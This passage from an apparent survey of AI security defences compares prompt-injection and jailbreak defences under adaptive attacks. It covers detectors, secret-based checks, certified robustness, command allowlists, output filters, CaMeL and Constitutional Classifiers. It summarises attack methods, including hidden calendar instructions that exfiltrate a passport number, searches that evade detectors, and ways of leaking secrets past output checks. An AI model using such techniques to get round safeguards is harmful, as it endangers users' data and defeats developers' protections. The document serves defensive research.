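*Repetition*, or prompt sandwiching, restates the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request. A developer can also put a warning about prompt injection there. The warning's position greatly affects how well it works. Without a defence, an attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 98% of the time. A description of prompt injection and two examples, added to the developer's instructions at the start, reduced this only to 90%. A description and one example placed after the retrieved email reduced it to 20%. But this placement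 also made ordinary summaries worse, lowering an automated quality score from 0.29 to as little as 0.12.

Zhan and colleagues tested delimiters, repetition and a written warning on Vicuna. Repetition did best against ordinary injections, partly because it made the small model produce more malformed replies, which counted as failed attacks. Adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 50% of the time against all three, and against the other five defences in the study, one of which retrained the model. On Llama, ordinary injections had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence, so a static test would have made almost any repair look effective.

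### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Zhan and colleagues used small models that were already old. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested similar repairs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the company's other safeguards switched off. In the main comparison, Gemini acted as an assistant with access to a calendar. The conversation contained the user's passport number, and the user asked for a summary of an event that the attacker had shared. The attacker had hidden instructions in the event for Gemini to copy the passport number into the event's description, where the attacker could read it.

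The attacker did not know the number or the rest of the conversation, so he needed one text that would work on many users. The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which Gemini took exactly the action he wanted.

Three automated methods searched for such a text. Two had language models write and revise it in ordinary language, and the third added random tokens. Each method optimised its text against Gemini without the repair for the static test, and with the repair in place for the adaptive test. With no repair, the methods succeeded in 97% to 100% of conversations, and a highly successful text could cost the attacker less than $10. The table shows the best of the three results for each repair.

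| Repair | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Marking | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Description and examples of attacks, before the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini asked whether it is under attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Separate model that reads the retrieved text and Gemini's reply | 68.2% | 14.8% |
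| Separate model that reads only the user's request and Gemini's reply | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Marking seems almost as effective against adaptive attacks as against static ones, but only because one static method already got past it 75% of the time. The other two static methods succeeded 18% and 13% of the time, while their adaptive versions succeeded 82% and 65% of the time. A tester who had tried only one of those two static methods would have thought marking far more effective than it was.

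The adaptive attacks did worse than the static ones in two rows. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system guided the search poorly, much as obfuscated gradients do for images. An attacker who knows about a repair can still use a text prepared against the unrepaired system. His success rate is therefore at least 99.8% against the perplexity filter and at least 68.2% against the separate model that reads the retrieved text.

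Against paraphrasing, the adaptive random-token method had a success rate of 4.8%, while one of the ordinary-language methods reached 95.2%. Random strings can still survive paraphrasing, as Zhan and colleagues' attacker, who had much fuller access to a much weaker model, got them through most of the time.

The warning did well, but it told Gemini not to reveal the user's private information, and some users want their assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent. The model in the last row did best. It never reads the attacker's text and judges only whether Gemini's action makes sense given the user's request, so it checks the output more than the input. It can fail when the attacker wants something close to what the user wants. For example, if the user asks Gemini to forward some emails, an attack that changes only the address may look plausible. Shi and colleagues think the warning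 and the classifiers probably work better on this simple test, which has a single extra action, than they would on more complicated attacks.

The results also varied between versions of Gemini. Marking reduced the success rate of one static method from 82% to zero on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the same method still succeeded 75% of the time on Gemini 2.0. The earlier test used email instead of a calendar, so the change of model may not fully explain the difference. In the earlier tests, the separate model that read the retrieved text wrongly flagged 82% of harmless emails. These emails were spam, and the model had learned to detect unsafe content in general, so it would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary mail.

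### Why the team trained the model

Shi and colleagues concluded that external filters are brittle and don't fix the underlying problem, which is that the model confuses instructions with data. They therefore trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks paired with good replies. They got the good replies using two of the repairs in the table. They added the warning, collected replies in which the attack had failed, and used the model from the last row to remove any that still seemed to follow the attacker.

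The training lowered the attack success rate by an average of 47 percentage points across six comparisons. Random-token attacks almost stopped working. On an email task that used a tool from the training data, the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. On the calendar task, which used a tool left out of the training data, it fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The team found no noticeable loss of general ability.

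A static test would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

In the calendar test, a short warning in the input protected the model far better than training did. One attack method succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against the trained model with the warning. The advantage of training is that the developer doesn't have to forbid an action that users sometimes want. Shi and colleagues recommend using both, along with restrictions on the rest of the system.

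They also warn against waiting for better models to solve the problem. Gemini's general abilities had improved dramatically since early 2024, but its resistance to injection had not improved similarly. Some models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, presumably because they followed the attacker's instructions better too.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector is usually a small language model fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Like the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied, it fails if the attacker can find one input that gets past both the detector and the main model. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned detector caught 61% of ordinary injections. After the attacker optimised the text against both models, the detector caught 1% of the attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama.

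Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences in a study they published in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Nine work mainly by adding to or checking the input: marking, repetition, an automatically optimised safety prompt, four detectors and two checks that rely on a secret. The other three retrain the model. They tested the four detectors without giving the attacker the weights.

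The study used four kinds of attack. The first used gradients. The second used a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, based on the scores of its earlier ones. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence, so no defence was tested against all four.

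They ran most of the input-level tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an assistant reads messages, calendars and other material that may contain injections. The evolutionary search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It had access to the assistant's replies and, when there was a detector, the detector's score. The static attack was a single standard template. The table shows attack success rates and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with each repair in place. It includes MELON, one of the secret-based checks.

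| Repair | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Marking | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repetition | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
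| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (secret-based check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks on marking and repetition succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their own search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for marking used with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the repairs did little even against static attacks, which succeeded 28% of the time against marking and 21% against repetition, compared with 30% with no defence.

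A static test can also mislead when its attack fails even without a repair. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so every repair in the table would have had a perfect score. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model and 47% of the time with marking, but it ran only once for each task and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the attacker's success rate on GPT-5 Mini.

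PIGuard was the most resistant detector with Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74%. Part of PIGuard's apparent resistance may come from blocking a lot of harmless text. PromptGuard hardly interfered with either ordinary tasks or attacks. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notices, and a detector strict enough to reject them out of context would also reject many real notices.

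The detectors did make the search somewhat longer. Among successful searches, the median number of queries was 13 against undefended Gemini, 14 with marking, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker could easily make 46 queries on a copy of the assistant, but might not be able to if he had to send each attempt to a real user's inbox.

RPO, the optimised safety prompt, targets jailbreaks instead of injections. Its designers searched for wording that makes a model refuse a collection of known attacks. The gradient attack bypassed it 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%.

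People did even better than the automated search when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them. The best participant among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, and the participants as a group succeeded on every one. The group had an advantage because hundreds of people could try each challenge and only one needed to succeed.

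The competition's success rates per attempt are a poor measure of the defences, because the organisers paid extra for the shortest working text, and participants who had found one probably kept submitting shorter versions of it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without marking and 44% with it, but this doesn't mean that marking helped the attackers.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because detectors are easy to add and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But combining several detectors did not stop adaptive attacks.

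### Checks that rely on a secret

A detector looks for signs of an attack in the text. Another approach is to give the text to a model and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Data Sentinel, one of the two secret-based checks that Nasr and colleagues tested, tells a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and the system rejects the text.

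Data Sentinel's designers reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues tested it with two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative and judging whether it is spam, and the attacker had to make the main model do the wrong one. The reinforcement-learning attack got past the check every time, and the main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy. The check catches text that makes the detector abandon its instructions and fail to repeat the secret word. The successful texts let the detector repeat the word but still changed what the main model did, so the attacker never needed to discover it.

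MELON runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as a request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user, so MELON blocks it. This doubles much of the computation, and in the table Gemini completed fewer ordinary tasks with MELON.

On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, because some texts happened to work only in the normal run. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 95% of the time, since he could try to make the assistant behave differently in the second run. MELON therefore depended partly on keeping its design secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

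### What the attackers knew

The percentages from these studies can't be ranked against each other. *Marking* alone has a static attack success rate of 75% in Shi and colleagues' study and 28% with Gemini in Nasr and colleagues'. The first figure comes from texts that a program had optimised against the undefended model, and the second from a standard template. The adaptive rates are 82% and 99%, but the attackers' tasks also differed.

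| Study | Models | What the adaptive attacker could see | What he had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Replies, and for two methods the probabilities of certain replies | One text that works across many conversations |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two small open models | All weights and prompts | A new text for each of 100 tasks |
| Nasr and colleagues, evolutionary search | Four larger models | Replies and detector scores | A new text for each of 80 tasks |

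Pratap and colleagues' attackers don't appear in the table because they didn't adapt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks, because the studies use different harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. A repair with a 50% attack success rate in one study may therefore be weaker than one with a 90% rate in another.

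The three adaptive attackers in the table had information that ordinary criminals usually can't see, such as a detector's score or a company's hidden instructions. Their success rates show that the repairs can fail, but not how often they would fail in use. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker's access is a limitation, and add that they didn't test combinations of defences or measure how much the defences interfere with harmless use.

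### One attempt and fifteen

The effect of repeated attempts is easier to measure when nothing else changes. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference, has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another. In one, the defender decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the authors' response to the reviewers. In another, the defender must keep a password secret. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests.

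The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could change approach after seeing the defender's earlier replies. The defender started afresh each round, like an assistant that the same stranger keeps contacting in new conversations.

| Defending model | Attack success in the first round | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

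These figures come from the full paper of July 2026. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising when the contests ended.

Repetition alone could account for much of this increase, since a 1% chance per attempt adds up to about 14% over 15 independent attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which some attackers could not see their earlier attempts or the defender's replies. Attackers who could see this history won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none of 36, though both groups had 15 attempts. At least in these scenarios, the attackers succeeded because they learned from the replies.

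Memory can also help the defender. In another test on three scenarios, the attacker won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh and 31% when the defender could see the whole exchange. Showing an assistant a sender's earlier messages might therefore make it harder to attack, but an attacker can avoid this by writing from a new address each time.

Attacks that worked on one model often failed on another. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of messages, the sequences worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% against a different one. This is a further problem for testers who rely on lists of old prompts, since a new model may resist most of the prompts only because attackers wrote them for another model.

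Jain and colleagues also tested one input-level repair, a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the main description of its task over later additions that contradicted it. The attacker adapted to the defender's replies, which made this a harder test than a static list of attacks. Across six scenarios, the paragraph reduced the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%.

Most of the reduction came from two scenarios in which the attacker claimed false authority, for example by forging a reviewer's score. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 45 contests in one scenario and 10 of 45 in the other to zero in both, though zero wins in 45 contests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. In the password scenario, where the defender's failures didn't come from trusting the wrong party, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. In one of them, the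 defender refused to reveal the password, then included it while explaining how to write a database address.

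## Repairs that come with a guarantee

That last reply contained the password, so a few lines of ordinary code could have blocked it. The code would have worked however the attacker phrased his request, and nobody would have needed thousands of test prompts to confirm that.

A test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A certified guarantee is a proof about every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For an image classifier g and a photograph x, it usually takes the form

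g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ smaller than R

An attacker can get around this guarantee only by leaving the threat model, for example by making a change larger than R. Better gradients, more computing power and full knowledge of the system are not enough. The monotone malware detectors had a guarantee of this kind, since adding features could never lower a score, but it did not cover attackers who remove features. The value of any guarantee depends on how much of what real attackers can do is covered by its threat model.

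### Randomised smoothing

The best-known guarantee for large image classifiers comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The method adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, then runs the classifier on the noisy image. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common label.

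Suppose the classifier labels at least 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". The possible copies form a cloud centred on the photograph. An attacker who alters the photograph by a distance d, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, moves the centre of the cloud by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so "cat" should still win the vote. To find out how far the attacker must go, assume the worst about the classifier:

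1. It gives another label to at most 1% of the original cloud, but those copies could lie anywhere.
2. They help the attacker most where his move raises the probability most, which is at the edge of the cloud in the direction he is moving.
3. The worst possible classifier therefore answers "cat" up to a flat boundary at right angles to his move, and something else beyond it.
4. Along any one direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. A boundary that cuts off the last 1% lies 2.326 standard deviations from the centre.
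5. "Cat" keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the centre all the way to the boundary.

If p is the lower bound on the share of copies labelled "cat", the guaranteed radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Even with the worst possible classifier, "cat" still gets 91% of the votes after a change of size 0.5 and 63% after a change of size 1.

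This calculation assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival label. If the defender knows that no rival gets more than a share q, the radius is larger:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

With q = 0.002, for example, it rises to 1.30. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve on this formula without knowing more about the classifier, because for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

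A neural network's true vote shares are too hard to compute, so the defender must estimate them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its share. This procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. With σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous votes give a certified radius of 0.75, 10,000 give 1.60, and 100,000 give 1.91.

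The uncertified random defences described earlier had no proven limit on how far an attacker could shift the average answer, so their measured robustness lasted only until someone found a better way to search for damaging inputs. The bound for smoothing already allows for the best change an attacker could find, so it holds however much the attacker averages over the noise. The guarantee does require that the attacker cannot predict the particular noise and that the defender counts enough votes.

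### Certified accuracy and its cost

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, which changes the weights. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided retraining by having a diffusion model remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. They used existing models for both tasks, so their method is an input-level repair. It has the same main parts as DiffPure, which lost most of its measured robustness when tested with better attacks, but it counts votes in a way that supports a proof. It also removes the noise in a single step, because repeated steps tended to add details that weren't in the original image and caused the classifier to make mistakes.

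Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. Carlini and colleagues measured it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, using 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph.

| Noise (σ) | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
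| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because 10,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.80 at the lowest noise level and 1.60 at the middle one. Adding more noise allows larger changes to be certified but causes more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Cohen and colleagues had certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. At radius 3.0, the diffusion method did worse than an earlier method, which certified 23.4%.

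Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tried to reduce the tradeoff by choosing the noise level separately for each image. The proof still holds if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region, so they used a second smoothed model to choose the level and certify that choice. On ImageNet, their system certified 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. When they reran the 2022 method with σ = 0.5, it did better at the first two radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but certified nothing at 2.0.

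Certification is slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds to certify a small photograph using standard smoothing with 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds using their own method. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A service can save time by returning a label without calculating a radius. With 100 copies, this took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, but their system returned no label for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close.

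*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying almost ten times as fast. For small photographs, its certified accuracy at radius 3 is 81%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method it was compared with. The radius here is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so it is not comparable with the radii in the table. The method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation. A result about the approximation is a guarantee for the real network only if the difference between them has a proven limit.

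Another approach replaces voting with a network whose scores can't change quickly as the input moves. If moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d, then a positive score f(x) can't become negative within a distance of f(x)/K. The limit K is called a Lipschitz constant. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of these networks, a known K lets a defender certify an answer with a single run of the model.

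Keeping K small enough is difficult. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid K, but 30 layers that could each stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 would give a K of about 190,000 and a radius too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds a network from layers that never stretch distances. The largest version, with 2 billion weights, certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, less than half as many as smoothing with a diffusion model. Unlike smoothing, the method has no 0.1% chance of error in its guarantee, but it requires a purpose-built model, so it can't repair one already in use.

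### Outside the radius

A radius of 1 is small for a large photograph. Cohen and colleagues note that it allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image alters each value by about three quarters of a level. Many of the earlier tests allowed 8 levels per value, which corresponds to a distance of about 12. The accuracies in the table are therefore not comparable with those in the earlier tests of DiffPure or adversarial training.

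Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that these guarantees are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift a picture. Such attacks can change many pixel values without affecting what people see.

Even inside the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34, including the mislabelled ones. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate for the wrong label. Researchers can exclude such cases from the certified accuracy in a laboratory test because they know the correct labels, but a company that receives an image from a stranger doesn't know the correct label.

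Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security if users take them as general protection. They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radius learns where not to search. They acknowledge the objection that any certified improvement helps, but they think customers will probably misunderstand the improvement. This is mainly an argument about how companies describe certificates, and it doesn't weaken the proof for a defender whose threat model is small changes to correctly labelled images.

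An attacker inside the radius can't make another label the true winner, but Cohen and colleagues note that he can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often abstains. That may be all he wants if, for example, the system controls a gate.

A guarantee also fails if the calculation does not match the proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) rechecked a published system that discards some noisy copies before the vote. The system's radius formula used the label's share of the kept copies, but its proof concerned the share of all copies that were kept and given that label. Suppose the system keeps 80% of the copies and labels 99% of those "cat". Using 99% in the formula gives a radius of 1.16. But only 79.2% of all copies count as votes for "cat", with 0.8% for other labels, and the formula then gives a radius of 0.81. Sun and colleagues wrote their proofs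 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This protects against mistakes in the proof, but a program that calculates the radius could still use the wrong number.

### A list of approved commands

Smoothing relies on a measure of distance that suits pixels better than language, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For text, it is often easier to restrict what can reach the model.

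Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on robots that act on camera images and a written command. They found that slight misspellings could redirect a robot. A robot told to "put the bowl on the staove" might put the bowl on a plate. They tried five ways of cleaning up the command before it reached the robot's model, and let the attacker search for misspellings that worked against each one. An attack counted as successful if the robot completed the attacker's task and not the user's.

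| Change to the command | Ordinary performance kept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Replace unusual characters with standard ones | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Remove extra spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct the spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace with the nearest approved command | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The last method compares the user's text with a finite list of approved commands, scores each for shared words and similar spelling, and sends the robot the best match. This guarantees that the robot's model never receives a command outside the list. An attacker can no longer exploit odd spellings directly, and the developer can test every approved command in advance.

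The method doesn't guarantee that the robot receives the command the user meant. An attacker can sometimes find text that reads like one command but matches another, as the remaining 7.4% shows. Ordinary users can run into the same problem. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give the example of "move the mug next to the plate", which becomes "put the mug on the plate" if the list has no command for "next to". The method always picks the best match, however poor, so even nonsense produces a command. Requiring a minimum match score would let the robot ask the user to rephrase when no command matches well. A menu of buttons would remove the matching step, but users could request only what was on the menu.

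The 94.2% probably understates how much usability suffers, because the benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, while people at home would ask for things that aren't on the list. The list also doesn't protect against someone who openly sends a harmful command that is on it, or who alters what the camera sees. It makes a robot safe from malicious text only if every approved command is safe whenever someone might send it.

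### Checking replies for known secrets

A developer can also restrict what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions, including an access token and a database identifier. An attacking model sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies. A defence that combined a list of forbidden input patterns with a language model that screened each prompt was the first to suffer a serious leak, in round 39. An output check, which compared each reply with the text of the hidden instructions and blocked any reply that contained part of it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

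The study attributes the difference to the size of the two tasks. An input filter has to recognise every possible way of asking for a secret, while the output check only has to recognise three known strings. A prompt cannot change the rule used to compare strings, so if the code is correct and every reply passes through it, no reply can contain a listed secret exactly as written.

That guarantee is real but narrow. Suppose the secret is "K7429". The check blocks a reply containing "K7429", but a simple comparison would pass "K-7-4-2-9", the same characters in reverse, or "K followed by one less than 7430". The study acknowledges that reworded or encoded secrets could get past its check. Its scoring also looked for exact matches, so it would have missed most such leaks. The record of zero leaks in 15,000 attacks therefore adds little to what the code already guarantees, and it leaves open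 how often the attacker obtained a secret in another form. (Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.)

An attacker may not need the model to write the secret down. If the model truthfully answers yes-or-no questions about it, six questions are enough to identify one character out of 36 letters and digits, so 120 questions reveal a 20-character secret. The developer could add checks for common encodings, but there is no complete list of ways to express a secret.

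Keeping the secret away from the model gives a stronger guarantee, and the study recommends doing so wherever possible. A separate program can hold the database password and log in when the model requests a permitted search. As long as the program doesn't return the password with the results, the model never receives it and so can't reveal it in any encoding. But an attacker may still persuade the model to request a search it shouldn't.

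### Keeping untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions

Prompt injection exploits this ability to request actions. An assistant that reads strangers' emails can't restrict them to a list of approved sentences, but its designers can prevent the emails from controlling its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL to do this.

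Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the client whose address is in Tuesday's notes. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. One language model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, send the minutes to it.
2. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, a second language model reads the text and returns the requested value, here an address. This model can't use any tools.

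If someone hides "delete all the user's files" in the notes, the second model may be completely fooled, but it cannot delete anything. The first model never reads the sentence, so it can't add a deletion to the program. Unlike the detectors and warnings that adaptive attackers defeated, this protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

Even with the models separated, hidden text could make the second model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned but send the minutes to the attacker. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and the interpreter checks these records against rules before it uses a tool. A rule might forbid sending private documents to an address found in untrusted text unless the user confirms it.

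The design guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program and that no tool call breaks the rules. Someone still has to write rules that forbid the right things, and a user who gets too many requests for confirmation may approve them without reading them. The design also assumes that the user is honest, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks.

It also does not guarantee that what the assistant tells the user is true. If a recipe page contains a hidden line praising a brand of flour, the second model may still include the praise in its summary, because the program asked it to write a summary. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if the program opens a web page once for each unpaid bill, the page's owner can learn the number of unpaid bills by counting the visits.

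CaMeL can't safely carry out tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to choose the actions. A user may tell the assistant to "do whatever my manager asks in this email" or to follow the instructions on a web page. The first model would have to read the text to plan those steps, which would remove the protection. On AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues also used, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

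## What a repair that can be broken is still worth

CaMeL works only if the user is honest, so it can't help a company whose customers try to misuse its model. Companies rely largely on filters to stop jailbreaks. These filters come with no guarantee, and the companies expect someone to get past them eventually.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defends this approach in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably beyond every developer at present. The company therefore tries to make each bypass either narrow, so that it unlocks little, or very expensive to find, and it monitors use to shut down attacks that succeed. A breakable filter may still turn away people with little skill or patience and make others spend time and money. It also gives the developer time to respond, and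 it exposes persistent attackers because their repeated attempts leave records.

The case against such filters is that they create false confidence. A company that believes its filter works may release a stronger model, or give the model more access, than it otherwise would. Filters also get in the way of honest users, who don't expect to have to try fifty different wordings. Whether a filter is worth having depends on how much harder it makes an attack, weighed against the trouble it causes everyone else.

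### What a bypass costs the attacker

Suppose a bypass costs F to find and c to use, and people use it n times before the developer blocks it. If they share the cost of finding it, an attack worth V pays when

V > F/n + c

If finding the bypass takes $2,000 of work and each use costs $1, an attacker who wants a single answer worth $500 won't bother. If a hundred people split the work and use the bypass once each, each person's total cost falls to $21, well below the value of the answer. To deter these attackers, the developer has to block the bypass before its fifth use.

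Attackers share what they find. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a forum member who posted a complete jailbreak file and material explaining it. The security company Bitsight found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still circulating, although that doesn't prove they work on current models.

An attacker can also use a different model. If a free model with no filter would serve him just as well, a filter on a stronger model hardly hinders him. V is therefore only the extra benefit he gets from using the filtered model instead of an unfiltered one, and filters matter most where weaker models are of little use.

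### Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the best-documented filters guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write harmful and harmless requests and replies, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known types of jailbreak.

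They trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as the model writes it, estimates after each token whether the full reply will be harmful, and can stop it partway. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training examples.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. From usage logs, they estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. To succeed fully, a participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard, although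 participants knew the system's design and most could resubmit after learning which answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues' prototype defense against jailbreaks refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. They then built a lighter version that covered only chemical weapons. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. But only the prototype had been through thousands of hours of attacks by people, so the low refusal rate and the strongest evidence of robustness came from different systems. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

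Some attacks on the prototype partly succeeded. The best participant got six fully detailed answers across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues argue that these would be of limited help in making a weapon, which takes many steps. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker may find a missing answer elsewhere, so the true protection is probably weaker. The researchers call their model illustrative.

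In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) revised the design after further testing exposed weaknesses. The original output classifier didn't see the prompt, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the whole exchange. The new classifier reads the prompt and reply together, which takes 50% more computation.

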